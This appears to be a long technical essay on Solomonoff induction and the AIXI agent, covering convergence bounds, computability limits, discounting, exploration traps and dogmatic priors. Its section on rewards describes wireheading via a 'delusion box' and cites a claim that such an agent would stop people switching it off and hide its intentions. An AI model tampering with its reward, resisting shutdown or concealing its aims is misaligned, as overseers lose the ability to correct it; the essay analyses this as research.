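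In the example, the mixture gives 11111 a probability of 145/512, a total loss of 1.82 bits, which is within the 2-bit limit set by "always 1". A sixth 1 raises the loss to 1.994 bits, and it never reaches 2, however many 1s follow. Of the 1.82 bits, 1.68 come from the first symbol, because the example leaves out programs that hold 21/32 of the weight and counts their contribution as zero. The fair coin loses 5 bits on the same five symbols.

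This proof requires no assumptions about where the sequence comes from. But it only shows how well the mixture predicts relative to its members, so if all of them forecast badly, the mixture may too.

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

To show that the forecasts become correct, one has to assume that there are correct probabilities for them to approach. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 assumes that some computable distribution μ generates the sequence. If μ has weight w in the universal mixture M, then

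the expected sum, over all times t, of (M's probability of 0 at time t − μ's probability of 0 at time t)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) gives the bound in this form. It follows from the limit on total loss. In natural-logarithm units, M's expected excess loss over μ is at most ln(1/w), and by a standard inequality, the expected excess loss at each step is at least twice the squared error. The expected sum of squared errors over infinitely many steps is therefore finite, so the errors shrink to zero with probability 1.

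If w is 1/4, the bound is 0.69, so the expected number of forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more is at most 69. A source that takes 1000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), which raises this limit to about 35,000. The theorem does not determine when these errors happen.

If the predictor always names the symbol to which it gives the higher probability, we can also count its wrong guesses. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit of log loss, so the predictor makes at most 1000 wrong guesses on a deterministic source with a weight of 2^(−1000). When the source involves chance, even a forecaster who knows μ makes mistakes. Hutter shows in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that if such a forecaster expects to make E mistakes, the number of extra mistakes the mixture makes grows no faster than the square root of E.

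Hutter considers it a very weak assumption that the source is computable, because all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision, at least in a probabilistic sense. He also shows that the source need not be in the mixture. If the total divergence between the source and some hypothesis in the mixture never exceeds c, the bound on the expected excess loss grows by only c. Sterkenburg replies that computability is still an assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that statisticians are limited to what is computable but that nature, as far as he knew, is not.

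A weaker claim avoids this dispute. Whatever nature does, people can only use computable predictors, and the limit on total loss guarantees that a mixture of all of them does almost as well as any one of them on every sequence. This would be a very good reason to use the mixture, but the mixture is not computable, so people can't use it.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's target in 1963 was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be a search for a universal formal method of induction. Sterkenburg restates his two requirements. The method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method can do both, because anyone who has a computable predictor p can construct a sequence that defeats it:

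1. Run p before any symbol has appeared, to get its probability that the first symbol is 1.
2. If this is at most ½, make the first symbol 1. Otherwise make it 0. Either way, p gave the actual symbol a probability of at most ½.
3. Run p on the sequence so far, choose the next symbol in the same way, and repeat this forever.

Because p is a program, these steps also form a program, so the sequence is computable. The predictor p loses at least 1 bit on every symbol, while a predictor that carries out the three steps loses nothing.

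The sequence that defeats a predictor can be simple. The statistician who spread her prior evenly over the possible fractions of black ravens gives the next 1 a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of symbols so far + 2). This is ½ at the start, so the first symbol is 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the second symbol is 0, which brings it back to ½. Continuing this way produces 101010…. She could add "alternating" to her hypotheses, but her new rule would still be computable, so another sequence would defeat it.

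The mixture of all computable predictors avoids this failure only because it is not computable. For any computable sequence, one member of the mixture predicts it perfectly, so the mixture's total loss on that sequence is finite. If the mixture were computable, the three steps would contradict this by producing a computable sequence on which it lost at least 1 bit per symbol forever. The difficulty is in assembling the mixture, because some programs produce forecasts for a while and then get stuck, and no program can list exactly the ones that never get stuck.

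### Admitting programs that get stuck

Solomonoff knew in 1964 that this mixture was not computable, and he also proposed other versions. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, later made them rigorous. Their solution is to include programs that get stuck. A hypothesis's probabilities for the next symbol may then add up to less than 1, but a program can list all hypotheses of this wider kind.

The resulting mixture M is semicomputable, which means that a program can approach M(x) from below by continually searching for programs that print x and adding the weight of each one it finds. M also belongs to the class of hypotheses it mixes. It therefore seems to satisfy both of Putnam's requirements, with "semicomputable" in place of "computable".

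Sterkenburg argues that it fails because a forecast is the fraction M(x1)/M(x), and when the estimates of the top and bottom both rise, the fraction can move in either direction. He also proves that no other program could approach the forecasts from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the program shows that the probability of another 1 is above ½. This must happen eventually, since an endless run of 1s is computable and M learns it. We would then write a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but M gives the wrong symbol a probability above ½ infinitely often, which contradicts the result that M learns every computable sequence.

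M's forecasts are therefore only limit-computable. Someone who wanted to use them would have to decide when to stop waiting for better guesses. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make it, the forecasts can't be obtained by computation. Widening the class again to include all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because the same argument applies to that class.

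Sterkenburg also asks what advantage M has if we give up on computing the forecasts. The simpler mixture over computable distributions is just as reliable for computable sources, and its probabilities add up to 1. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

That seems right if a method is something a person could follow. Solomonoff's definition is still valid as a definition, but the comparison with chess is weaker still. For every computable approximation of M, however large, some computable sequence makes it predict wrongly at every step, so no such approximation has the guarantee that made M attractive.

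### How complex a strong predictor must be

Legg (2006) proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program can learn every reasonably simple sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. He considers predictors that name a single next symbol, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

The proof builds on the diagonal argument. A program can generate the sequence that defeats p using only a copy of p and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than p, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that learns all sequences up to a complexity of n bits must have a complexity of at least n bits, minus a constant.

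Predictors not much longer than this exist. Legg describes one that contains a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits print forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough symbols, then copies the forecast of one that agrees with the data. It works, but no general procedure can calculate h from n.

Mathematicians also can't expect to find very powerful predictors by proof. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in some consistent formal system for one that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a description of the predictor much shorter than n bits, which Legg's first result rules out for large n. So beyond some value of n, which Legg puts at around 1000 for reasonable formal systems,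 these predictors exist but nobody can prove that any particular program is one of them.

These results have limited practical importance because the sequences that cause the trouble are extremely slow to compute. Legg also shows that one short predictor eventually learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. It is hard to think of real data that takes longer. But after 100 observations, this predictor would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. For the sequences it can learn, then, the obstacle is computation, as Hutter claims.

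### Defects that more computation would not remove

The convergence theorem holds with probability 1, which still allows exceptions. A fair coin could land heads forever, and M would then assign heads a probability near 1 instead of ½. The theorem doesn't establish that all the exceptions are as atypical as this one. The standard definition of a random sequence, due to Per Martin-Löf, excludes such atypical sequences because it requires a sequence to pass every statistical test that a program could carry out.

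Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal prior and a random sequence of fair coin tosses on which the prior's forecasts do not converge to ½. Earlier published proofs that the forecasts converge on every random sequence contained an error. Hutter and Muchnik also built a non-universal mixture that does converge on all random sequences, but they left open whether every universal prior fails on some random sequence. Because the sequences on which a universal prior fails have probability zero, the result matters more for the elegance of the theory than for practical forecasting.

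Another defect is that M's errors are larger at times that are easy to describe. Hutter notes that, up to a constant factor, M's probability for the wrong symbol at time t is at least 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the complexity of the number t. On a long run of 1s, for example, the program "print 1s until time t, then print 0" is short whenever t is easy to describe. A typical number near a million takes about 20 bits to specify, but 2²⁰ takes fewer, so M gives a change a higher probability at that moment than at neighbouring ones. The errors still have a finite sum, as the theorem requires, but they shrink slowly at such times. They arise because M keeps hypotheses like "all emeralds are grue", in which the colour changes at the end of a round-numbered year.

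The most serious defect concerns data that only partly follow a rule. Suppose every second symbol copies the one before it, as in 00110011, while the symbols in the odd places follow no computable rule. In 2009 Hutter remarked that every child would soon predict the copies, but that nobody knew whether Solomonoff's method would. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, point out that ordinary classification has this form. A program that reads handwriting receives an image, then its label, then another image. A simple rule may give the label for each image, but there is no reason to expect a computable source for the images.

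The convergence theorem does not apply here, because the whole sequence has no computable source. The limit on M's total loss doesn't guarantee that M will predict the copies well either. M contains the hypothesis "toss a coin, then copy the result", which loses 1 bit on each odd symbol and nothing on the copies. M's total loss is at most slightly higher than this, but if M predicts some odd symbols better than a coin toss would, it can lose the saved bits on the copies and stay within the limit.

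M's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. This had hardly mattered before, but Lattimore and colleagues found that the answer here depends on it. Solomonoff had also proposed a normalised version of M, which divides each probability by their sum. For every computable rule of this kind, the normalised version's probability for the correct symbol approaches 1 wherever the rule applies. The plain version can fail even on the copying rule. Lattimore and colleagues prove this by choosing the odd symbols so that M repeatedly gives a substantial probability to the sequence ending.

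The failure is only partial, since M still ends up giving the correct copy a higher probability than the wrong symbol. Normalising doesn't make the forecasts any less computable, as both versions are limit-computable. A computer with unlimited power could run either version, but that would not settle which one gives the right probabilities. This conceptual question was still open when Hutter wrote that only computational questions remained.

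The 2011 result gives no rate of learning and covers only rules that determine the selected symbol with certainty. In medical diagnosis, the same symptoms can have different causes, so a useful rule would give probabilities. Lattimore and colleagues left that case open.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) solves the problem for a different universal predictor. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and it may answer borderline questions at random. Suppose a program asks whether its own chance of printing 1 is above ½, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the chance is exactly ½, which is a borderline case where a random answer is allowed. This lets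 a universal predictor belong to the class of hypotheses it mixes, and any program using the oracle can compute its forecasts.

Kusum uses this to build a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The hypothesis and the predictor have exactly the same loss on symbols the rule doesn't cover, so the predictor can no longer make up for bad forecasts of the selected symbols by doing well on the others. The predictor's expected total squared error on the selected symbols is at most half of (K + C) ln 2, where K is the length of the rule in bits and C is a constant. This proof doesn't work for the ordinary predictor, because its forecasts are only limit-computable and a hypothesis that copied them might not belong to its mixture. Kusum says the new result does not settle the question for that predictor.

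### Is passive prediction solved?

In 2009 Hutter called Solomonoff's scheme a "universal (formal, but incomputable) solution" to all passive prediction problems. The scheme essentially solves the problem of forecasting a sequence from an unknown computable source when the aim is a small total error in the long run. It has an exact definition and a proven error bound, and the remaining doubts concern the choice of machine, which sets the size of the constant in that bound.

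The phrase "all passive prediction problems" is too broad. Reading handwriting and diagnosing patients are passive problems in Hutter's sense when the forecast doesn't affect the data, but the guarantee for them depends on which version of the predictor one uses. When the rules involve chance, even the normalised version lacks the guarantee.

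## How decisions are made from predictions

To decide what to do, an agent needs both a forecast and the reward for each outcome. After 11111, the mixture of three hypotheses gives another 1 a probability of 0.886. Suppose a correct bet on the next bit wins 1 and a wrong bet loses 5. A bet on 1 then earns 0.886 × 1 − 0.114 × 5 on average, or about 0.32, so it is better than not betting. This average of the rewards, weighted by their probabilities, is called the expected reward. If a wrong bet lost 10 instead, the expected reward would be negative, and not betting would be better.

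For a single bet, comparing expected rewards is enough. A series of actions is harder to judge because an early action can change what the agent later knows and is able to do.

### Planning when the probabilities are known

Bellman's equation deals with a series of actions by working backwards. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, applies it to an agent that knows its environment μ and has a fixed number of cycles to live. Let h be the history so far, a an action, and e what the environment may return, including a reward r. The value of h is then

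An agent can use predictions to make decisions by choosing the action with the highest expected total reward. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the percept that follows, and r the reward included in e. If μ(e | h, a) is the probability of e given h and a, the value of the history is V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ μ(e | h, a) [r + V(hae)], where hae is the history extended by a and e. The sum gives the expected total reward for each action, assuming that later actions are chosen by the same rule, and the agent takes the action for which this sum is largest.

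V(h) is the expected total of the rewards still to come after history h if the agent always chooses the best action. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the value of the new history for each possible outcome, then averages these sums, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The highest average is V(h), and the agent takes the action that produced it. V is 0 after the last cycle, so the calculation starts there.

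Shannon's procedure for chess also works backwards, but it assumes the opponent will find the best reply, while Bellman's equation averages over the possible outcomes. Both require looking ahead. Hutter notes that an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very bad chess, even if it received extra rewards based on the number of pieces.

In most applications, V depends on the current state of the environment, such as the position on a chessboard. Hutter uses the complete history because he doesn't want to assume that any shorter summary is enough. But a complete history never occurs twice, so the agent can't learn a situation's value by returning to it.

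If we replace each V on the right-hand side with its own definition, and repeat this until the last cycle, the equation becomes a tree. Planning with this tree is called expectimax, because it alternates between expected values and maxima. Suppose the agent can now place only one bet, on either the sixth or the seventh bit, and can see the sixth before betting on the seventh. Under the hypothesis "1 five times, then 0", every bit after the fifth is 0.

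```
After 11111: best value 0.98
|
+-- bet on 1 now: average 0.32
|     +-- sixth bit is 1 (0.886): win 1
|     +-- sixth bit is 0 (0.114): lose 5
|
+-- watch the sixth bit: average 0.98
      +-- it is 1 (0.886): bet on 1 next, worth 0.988
      |     +-- seventh bit is 1 (0.998): win 1
      |     +-- seventh bit is 0 (0.002): lose 5
      +-- it is 0 (0.114): bet on 0 next, worth 0.909
            +-- seventh bit is 0 (0.985): win 1
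            +-- seventh bit is 1 (0.015): lose 5
```

The tree leaves out refusing to bet, which is worth 0, and bets on the less likely bit, which lose money on average.

Watching first raises the value from 0.32 to 0.98. The seventh bit is no easier to predict now than the sixth, so a bet placed now on either would be worth 0.32. The gain of 0.66 comes entirely from seeing the sixth bit, which rules out either "always 1" or "1 five times, then 0". The agent should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.66 to see that bit first, and it needs no separate reward for curiosity to do so. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that an agent of this kind explores only when it expects the information to be useful, unlike systems that receive a bonus for anything new.

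The example also shows that the choice of language for the hypotheses can do harm when the agent has to bet at once. In the second language of the earlier example, "1 five times, then 0" has the short description, so that agent would bet on 0 and lose 5 if the source is "always 1". An agent that may wait will, in either language, watch the sixth bit and bet that the seventh will match it.

### Putting the universal prior into the plan

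The probabilities in the tree did not come from a known environment. They came from a mixture of hypotheses, and the calculation worked just as well. Hutter observes that μ can describe either chance in the environment or the agent's uncertainty about which environment is the real one. To get AIXI, he replaces μ by a universal prior over programs that read actions and print observations and rewards. In his 2009 paper Hutter writes the result in one line:

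aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. The current cycle is k, the last cycle is m, and a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards. The final sum includes every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is the universal machine. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The final sum gives the weight of one possible course of events. It adds 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, over all programs q that would print exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions. The first k − 1 cycles have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that contradicts them, which has the same effect as conditioning on them with Bayes's rule. The formula omits the usual division by the total remaining weight because dividing would rescale every action's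 score equally. Each q is deterministic, but a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce a random environment, just as a list of all possible coin-toss records can represent a coin.

The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. The expectimax tree is to their left, with a Σ wherever the environment responds and a max wherever the agent chooses. "Arg max" means the formula returns the best action rather than its value. The agent takes this one action, sees what happens, and repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

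The order of the maxima and averages matters. In the bet, an agent that fixed all its actions before averaging would have to bet on the seventh bit without knowing the sixth, and its best plan would be worth 0.32. An agent that made all its choices after the averaging had fixed every bit would already know the bits when it bet, and would expect to win 1 every time. Alternating the maxima and averages in time order gives 0.98, because each choice can depend on everything the agent has seen so far and on nothing later.

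The formula contains no learning rule, and AIXI learns only by programs dropping out of the mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more briefly as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. No other policy has a higher expected reward under this prior. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment, because its actions determine what it sees and some mistakes are irreversible.

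### How far ahead to look

Besides the universal machine, the formula leaves the last cycle m and the rewards for someone else to specify. Hutter wrote in 2003 that the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI is the choice of horizon, which is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. People rarely know in advance how long an agent will run, and Hutter (2006) notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that this often depends on how well the agent performs.

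Making m infinite avoids the choice but can lead an agent to put off its reward forever. Hutter showed this in 2003, writing that "immortal agents are lazy". In his example, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With 110 days to live, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer the life, the later the holiday should begin, so an agent that plans for an endless life works forever and gets no reward. Better predictions would not help, because this agent already knows its environment perfectly.

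Looking a constant number of steps ahead can fail just as badly. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a single reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 in the first step, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one waits for the 2/3. At the second step, it waits again for the 3/4. It never collects anything, although at every step it intends to collect at the next one. Game programs often use a fixed search depth, and Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble only because most games do not reward such delay.

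The standard remedy is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes the 3/4 in the third step, because waiting for 4/5 would be worth only 0.72 by then. It also keeps to its plans. But γ also limits how far ahead the agent plans. With γ = 0.95, a reward loses half its weight in about 13 steps, and Hutter puts the limit of such an agent's planning at 10 to 20 cycles. For any fixed γ, some tasks require planning further ahead than the agent does.

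Lattimore and Hutter showed that a discounting scheme keeps an agent to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it gives to future dates change by a common factor as it ages. Many people violate this condition. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. If the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, geometric discounting is the only scheme that meets the condition, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. Other schemes can meet it if the weights are attached to fixed dates. For example, if a reward in cycle t always has the weight 1/(t(t+1)), half of the weight remaining at age k falls within the next k cycles, so the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. Hutter finds this appealing because people seldom plan for more years than they have already lived.

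None of this singles out one scheme for weighting rewards over time. In 2003 Hutter preferred the weight 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the date t, but said he did not know whether the horizon would prove marginal or central. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, now state that the trade-off between early and late rewards has no unique optimal solution and that someone has to choose. One can reasonably reply that patience is part of what an agent wants, so a theory of rational choice should not prescribe it. The theory's answer then depends on a goal that the theory does not provide.

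### Where the reward comes from

Hutter granted in 2009 that, except in special cases, people know neither the environment nor the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is, in advance. He addresses the unknown environment with the universal prior, but relies on the rewards the agent receives to supply the utility function. Genewein and colleagues describe the reward function as one more unknown that AIXI learns from experience. This is correct in that AIXI can learn which actions bring high rewards, but it cannot learn whether those actions should be rewarded.

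Hutter's doctor needs to know how much pain an extra month of life is worth before she chooses a treatment for the tumour, and running AIXI on an infinitely fast computer would not give her that value. This is a conceptual gap by Hutter's own standard, since his 2009 paper opens with Bellman's remark that stating a verbal problem precisely can itself be "a problem of major difficulty".

A defender of the claim that only computation remains can answer that people can reward good results without defining them, as a teacher can mark essays without a formula for good writing. Hutter had rewards given by humans in mind in 2003, when he wrote that humans will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what is good. This approach works only while the agent's reward matches the human's judgement, and an agent that maximises its reward has no reason to preserve that match.

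*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this problem with a "delusion box", which sits between the environment and the agent's senses and alters observations according to a program the agent chooses. An AIXI-like agent's reward is part of what it observes, so the agent can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than p. Not using it is worth less than p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

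Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not prove it, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to find the box. They apply similar reasoning to other agents. An agent with a goal defined by its observations will fake those observations, and one that seeks to predict correctly will give itself predictable observations. Only an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment leaves the box alone most of the time, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for general intelligence. But such an agent avoids the box only because it pursues knowledge instead of the tasks most people want done, such as treating a tumour or driving a car.

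Using the box is correct behavior for AIXI, because its formula requires whatever brings the most reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of such agents, includes a small grid with one tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. Stepping on the tile is the best move by the agent's standard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the agent would also have a motive to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the signal, and to hide its intentions until it could stop them. A faster computer would not correct this behavior and would make the agent better at it.

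One proposed solution is to define utility over the world instead of over the signal. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model. An agent whose goal is to remove a tumour gains nothing by faking the scan, because its model still contains the tumour. But its designers must describe a tumour before they know what form the learned model will take, and the agent must find the part of the model that matches their description. The agent also needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair, and answers that a bad model causes such simpler disasters anyway.

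Tom Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead distinguishes the true utility of a state from the reward the agent observes, which a tampered sensor may have changed. If a sensor reports 1 whatever happens, its reports carry no information about the true utility, so an agent that maximises true utility has no reason to value them. Both proposals look like improvements, but they change what the agent maximises, so they try to complete the definition rather than compute it faster.

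### Utilities without rewards, and hypotheses that stop

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) defines a version of AIXI that doesn't have to maximise rewards. The user supplies a utility function that assigns a number to every complete history, and the agent maximises the function's expected value. The function can be a sum of discounted rewards, or it can express a preference for certain observations. This makes the goal easier to specify separately from the environment, but someone still has to specify it.

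Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means that as a history unfolds, the utilities of all its possible continuations must converge to a single number. Events in the very distant future can then make only a small difference. They prove that an optimal policy always exists under this condition. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if the agent earns 1 − 1/t by acting for the first time in step t, and there is no discounting, acting one step later is always better, much as in the examples of endless delay. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A utility of 1 for never pressing a button and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because a press remains possible after any number of steps, but the optimal policy is clearly never to press it.

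Some programs get stuck, so the predicted probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. A planning agent has to give the missing probability some value, usually by treating it as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more rewards.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment that offers two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards in step t have weight 2^(−t), so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe.

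But a hypothesis may stop predicting without implying that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. They suggest treating missing probability as ignorance, so that anything could follow, and valuing each policy by the worst continuation. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent should take the risk. If 0 is also a possible reward and none are negative, the worst continuation is as bad as death, so both interpretations give the policy the same value. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, as in Solomonoff's normalised predictor, makes the risky policy worth 2.

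Another awkward consequence of the death reading is that an agent whose rewards are all negative tries to die, because a history that stops is better than one that continues. Adding the same number to every reward can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, although this would change nothing for an agent sure of a fixed lifespan. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter on agents with all-negative rewards.

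Reading the missing probability as ignorance does not settle how to define expected reward either. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone gives no reason to expect the worst, and suggest looking for a better justified way to rescale the probabilities. Sixteen years after writing that only computational problems remained, Hutter was still asking how to define AIXI's expected reward when some of its hypotheses stop making predictions.

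## How acting makes learning harder

In the bet on the sixth bit, the agent could learn by watching, because the bit would appear whether or not anyone bet on it. A passive predictor can always test every hypothesis against each new symbol and so gradually correct a bad prior. An agent that acts sees only what follows from the action it took. If it has a false belief about an action it never takes, nothing it observes will contradict that belief.

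Part of the passive result carries over. Hutter proved in his 2005 book that while AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the true value. But its estimates for other policies can stay wrong forever, and it needs those estimates to judge whether to switch policies.

An agent therefore has to divide its time between exploitation (doing what has worked so far) and exploration (trying something else to learn from it). Even simple versions of this problem are hard. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that one version so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Leike (2016) writes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that when the environment is known, the optimal policy is mathematically clear and the difficulty is in computing it, but when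 the environment is unknown, it is generally not clear how much to explore.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent faces a box with two levers. The left one gives a reward of 0.5 per pull until the right one is first pulled. That first pull of the right lever fixes all rewards from then on, whatever the agent does. They are all 1 in the good world and all 0 in the bad world. The agent knows all of this except which world it is in.

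| Policy | Long-run average in the good world | Long-run average in the bad world |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the right lever at some point | 1 | 0 |
| Always pull the left lever | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both worlds look the same until the agent pulls the right lever, so no policy can be the best one in both.

A Bayesian agent that gives the good world probability p expects a reward of p per step from the right lever and 0.5 from the left one. If p is 0.4, it pulls the left lever. It learns nothing from doing so, so p stays at 0.4 and it keeps pulling the left lever. The agent predicts its rewards of 0.5 with zero log loss, but in the good world it misses half of the reward it could have had. A bystander who saw someone else pull the right lever once would know which world it was.

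In the bad world, the right lever leads into a trap, a part of the environment with poor rewards and no way out. Traps make it hard to say what it means to learn to act well. One demanding standard is that an agent should be self-optimising, meaning that its average reward, counted from the start, converges to that of an agent that knew the environment all along. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy is self-optimising in every environment in a class, so is the agent that plans with a Bayesian mixture over that class. The theorem doesn't help AIXI, because the class of all computable environments includes both of the worlds above, and the table shows that no policy is self-optimising in both.

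In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Hutter proposed a more lenient standard, which ignores past losses. At every step, it compares the value of the agent's policy from its present position with the best value any policy could have from there. The difference is the agent's shortfall. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of its shortfalls so far does. For example, suppose one lever gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and an agent with a fixed discount factor pulls the worse one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent is weakly optimal on these levers because its mistakes become so rare that the average shortfall goes to zero, but it is not strongly optimal because the shortfall jumps up at each of those steps.

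An agent in a trap has no shortfall, because all its actions are equally bad. Pulling the right lever immediately therefore meets the strong standard in both worlds. Always pulling the left lever fails even the weak standard, because in the good world the shortfall is 0.5 at every step. So an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually pull the right lever, even if it thinks the chance of the good world is one in a million.

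### A prior that punishes every deviation

AIXI's choice in such cases depends on its prior, which depends on the universal machine that defines program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the machine can affect AIXI's choices. The paper's construction starts from any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever", and works as follows.

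1. Define an environment that behaves exactly as the original universal mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy, and that pays 0 forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
2. Build a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.
3. While the agent follows the policy, the two parts of the new prior make identical predictions. Bayes's rule therefore never changes their relative weights, which are 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε).

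If ε is 0.01, the agent remains about 99 per cent sure that any deviation leads to hell. A deviation is then worth at most 0.0099, even if the original mixture gives it the highest possible value of 1. The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as the original mixture values it above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call a prior like this dogmatic. With such a prior, AIXI can keep pulling a lever that gives a reward of 0.5 forever, even when the lever beside it gives 1.

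The dogmatic prior is still universal, since it gives every computable environment a positive weight. It would do little damage in passive prediction, because the original mixture has a weight of 0.005 within it, so switching to it can add at most 7.6 bits to the total log loss. But for an agent that acts, the same switch can determine every action it takes.

The prior can even spoil prediction, if the predictions are actions that earn rewards. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and the policy built into the prior guesses only every third bit correctly. AIXI then keeps following that policy, though tossing a coin would do better. In 2009 Hutter asked whether AIXI would predict sequences as well as Solomonoff's method does. With this prior it doesn't, unless it looks only one step ahead, so that later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

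Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. In its universal machine, every program begins with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's first m actions before the rest of the program reads them. Every scrambling has equal weight, so the expected reward is the same whatever the agent does. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

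One objection is that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, and hope that knowing about them will help in the search for a natural one. One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter, but then the choice of reference machine is arbitrary. A Bayesian agent does become strongly asymptotically optimal if it can always recover from its mistakes, its current observation contains everything relevant about the past, and it looks further and further ahead as it ages. But one can't always recover from mistakes when driving a car or treating a tumour.

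### Optimality theorems that every policy passes

Hutter's 2005 book supported AIXI with more than the fact that it maximises expected reward. It proved, for example, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2009 Hutter listed this among the "important results supporting the claim that AIXI is universally optimal".

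Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For example, if another policy gets more reward than doing nothing in one environment, the two policies must act differently after some history. A short program can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at that point, and 0 forever if it does anything else. The other policy does worse than doing nothing in this environment. The same argument applies to every policy, because the class always includes an environment that rewards it.

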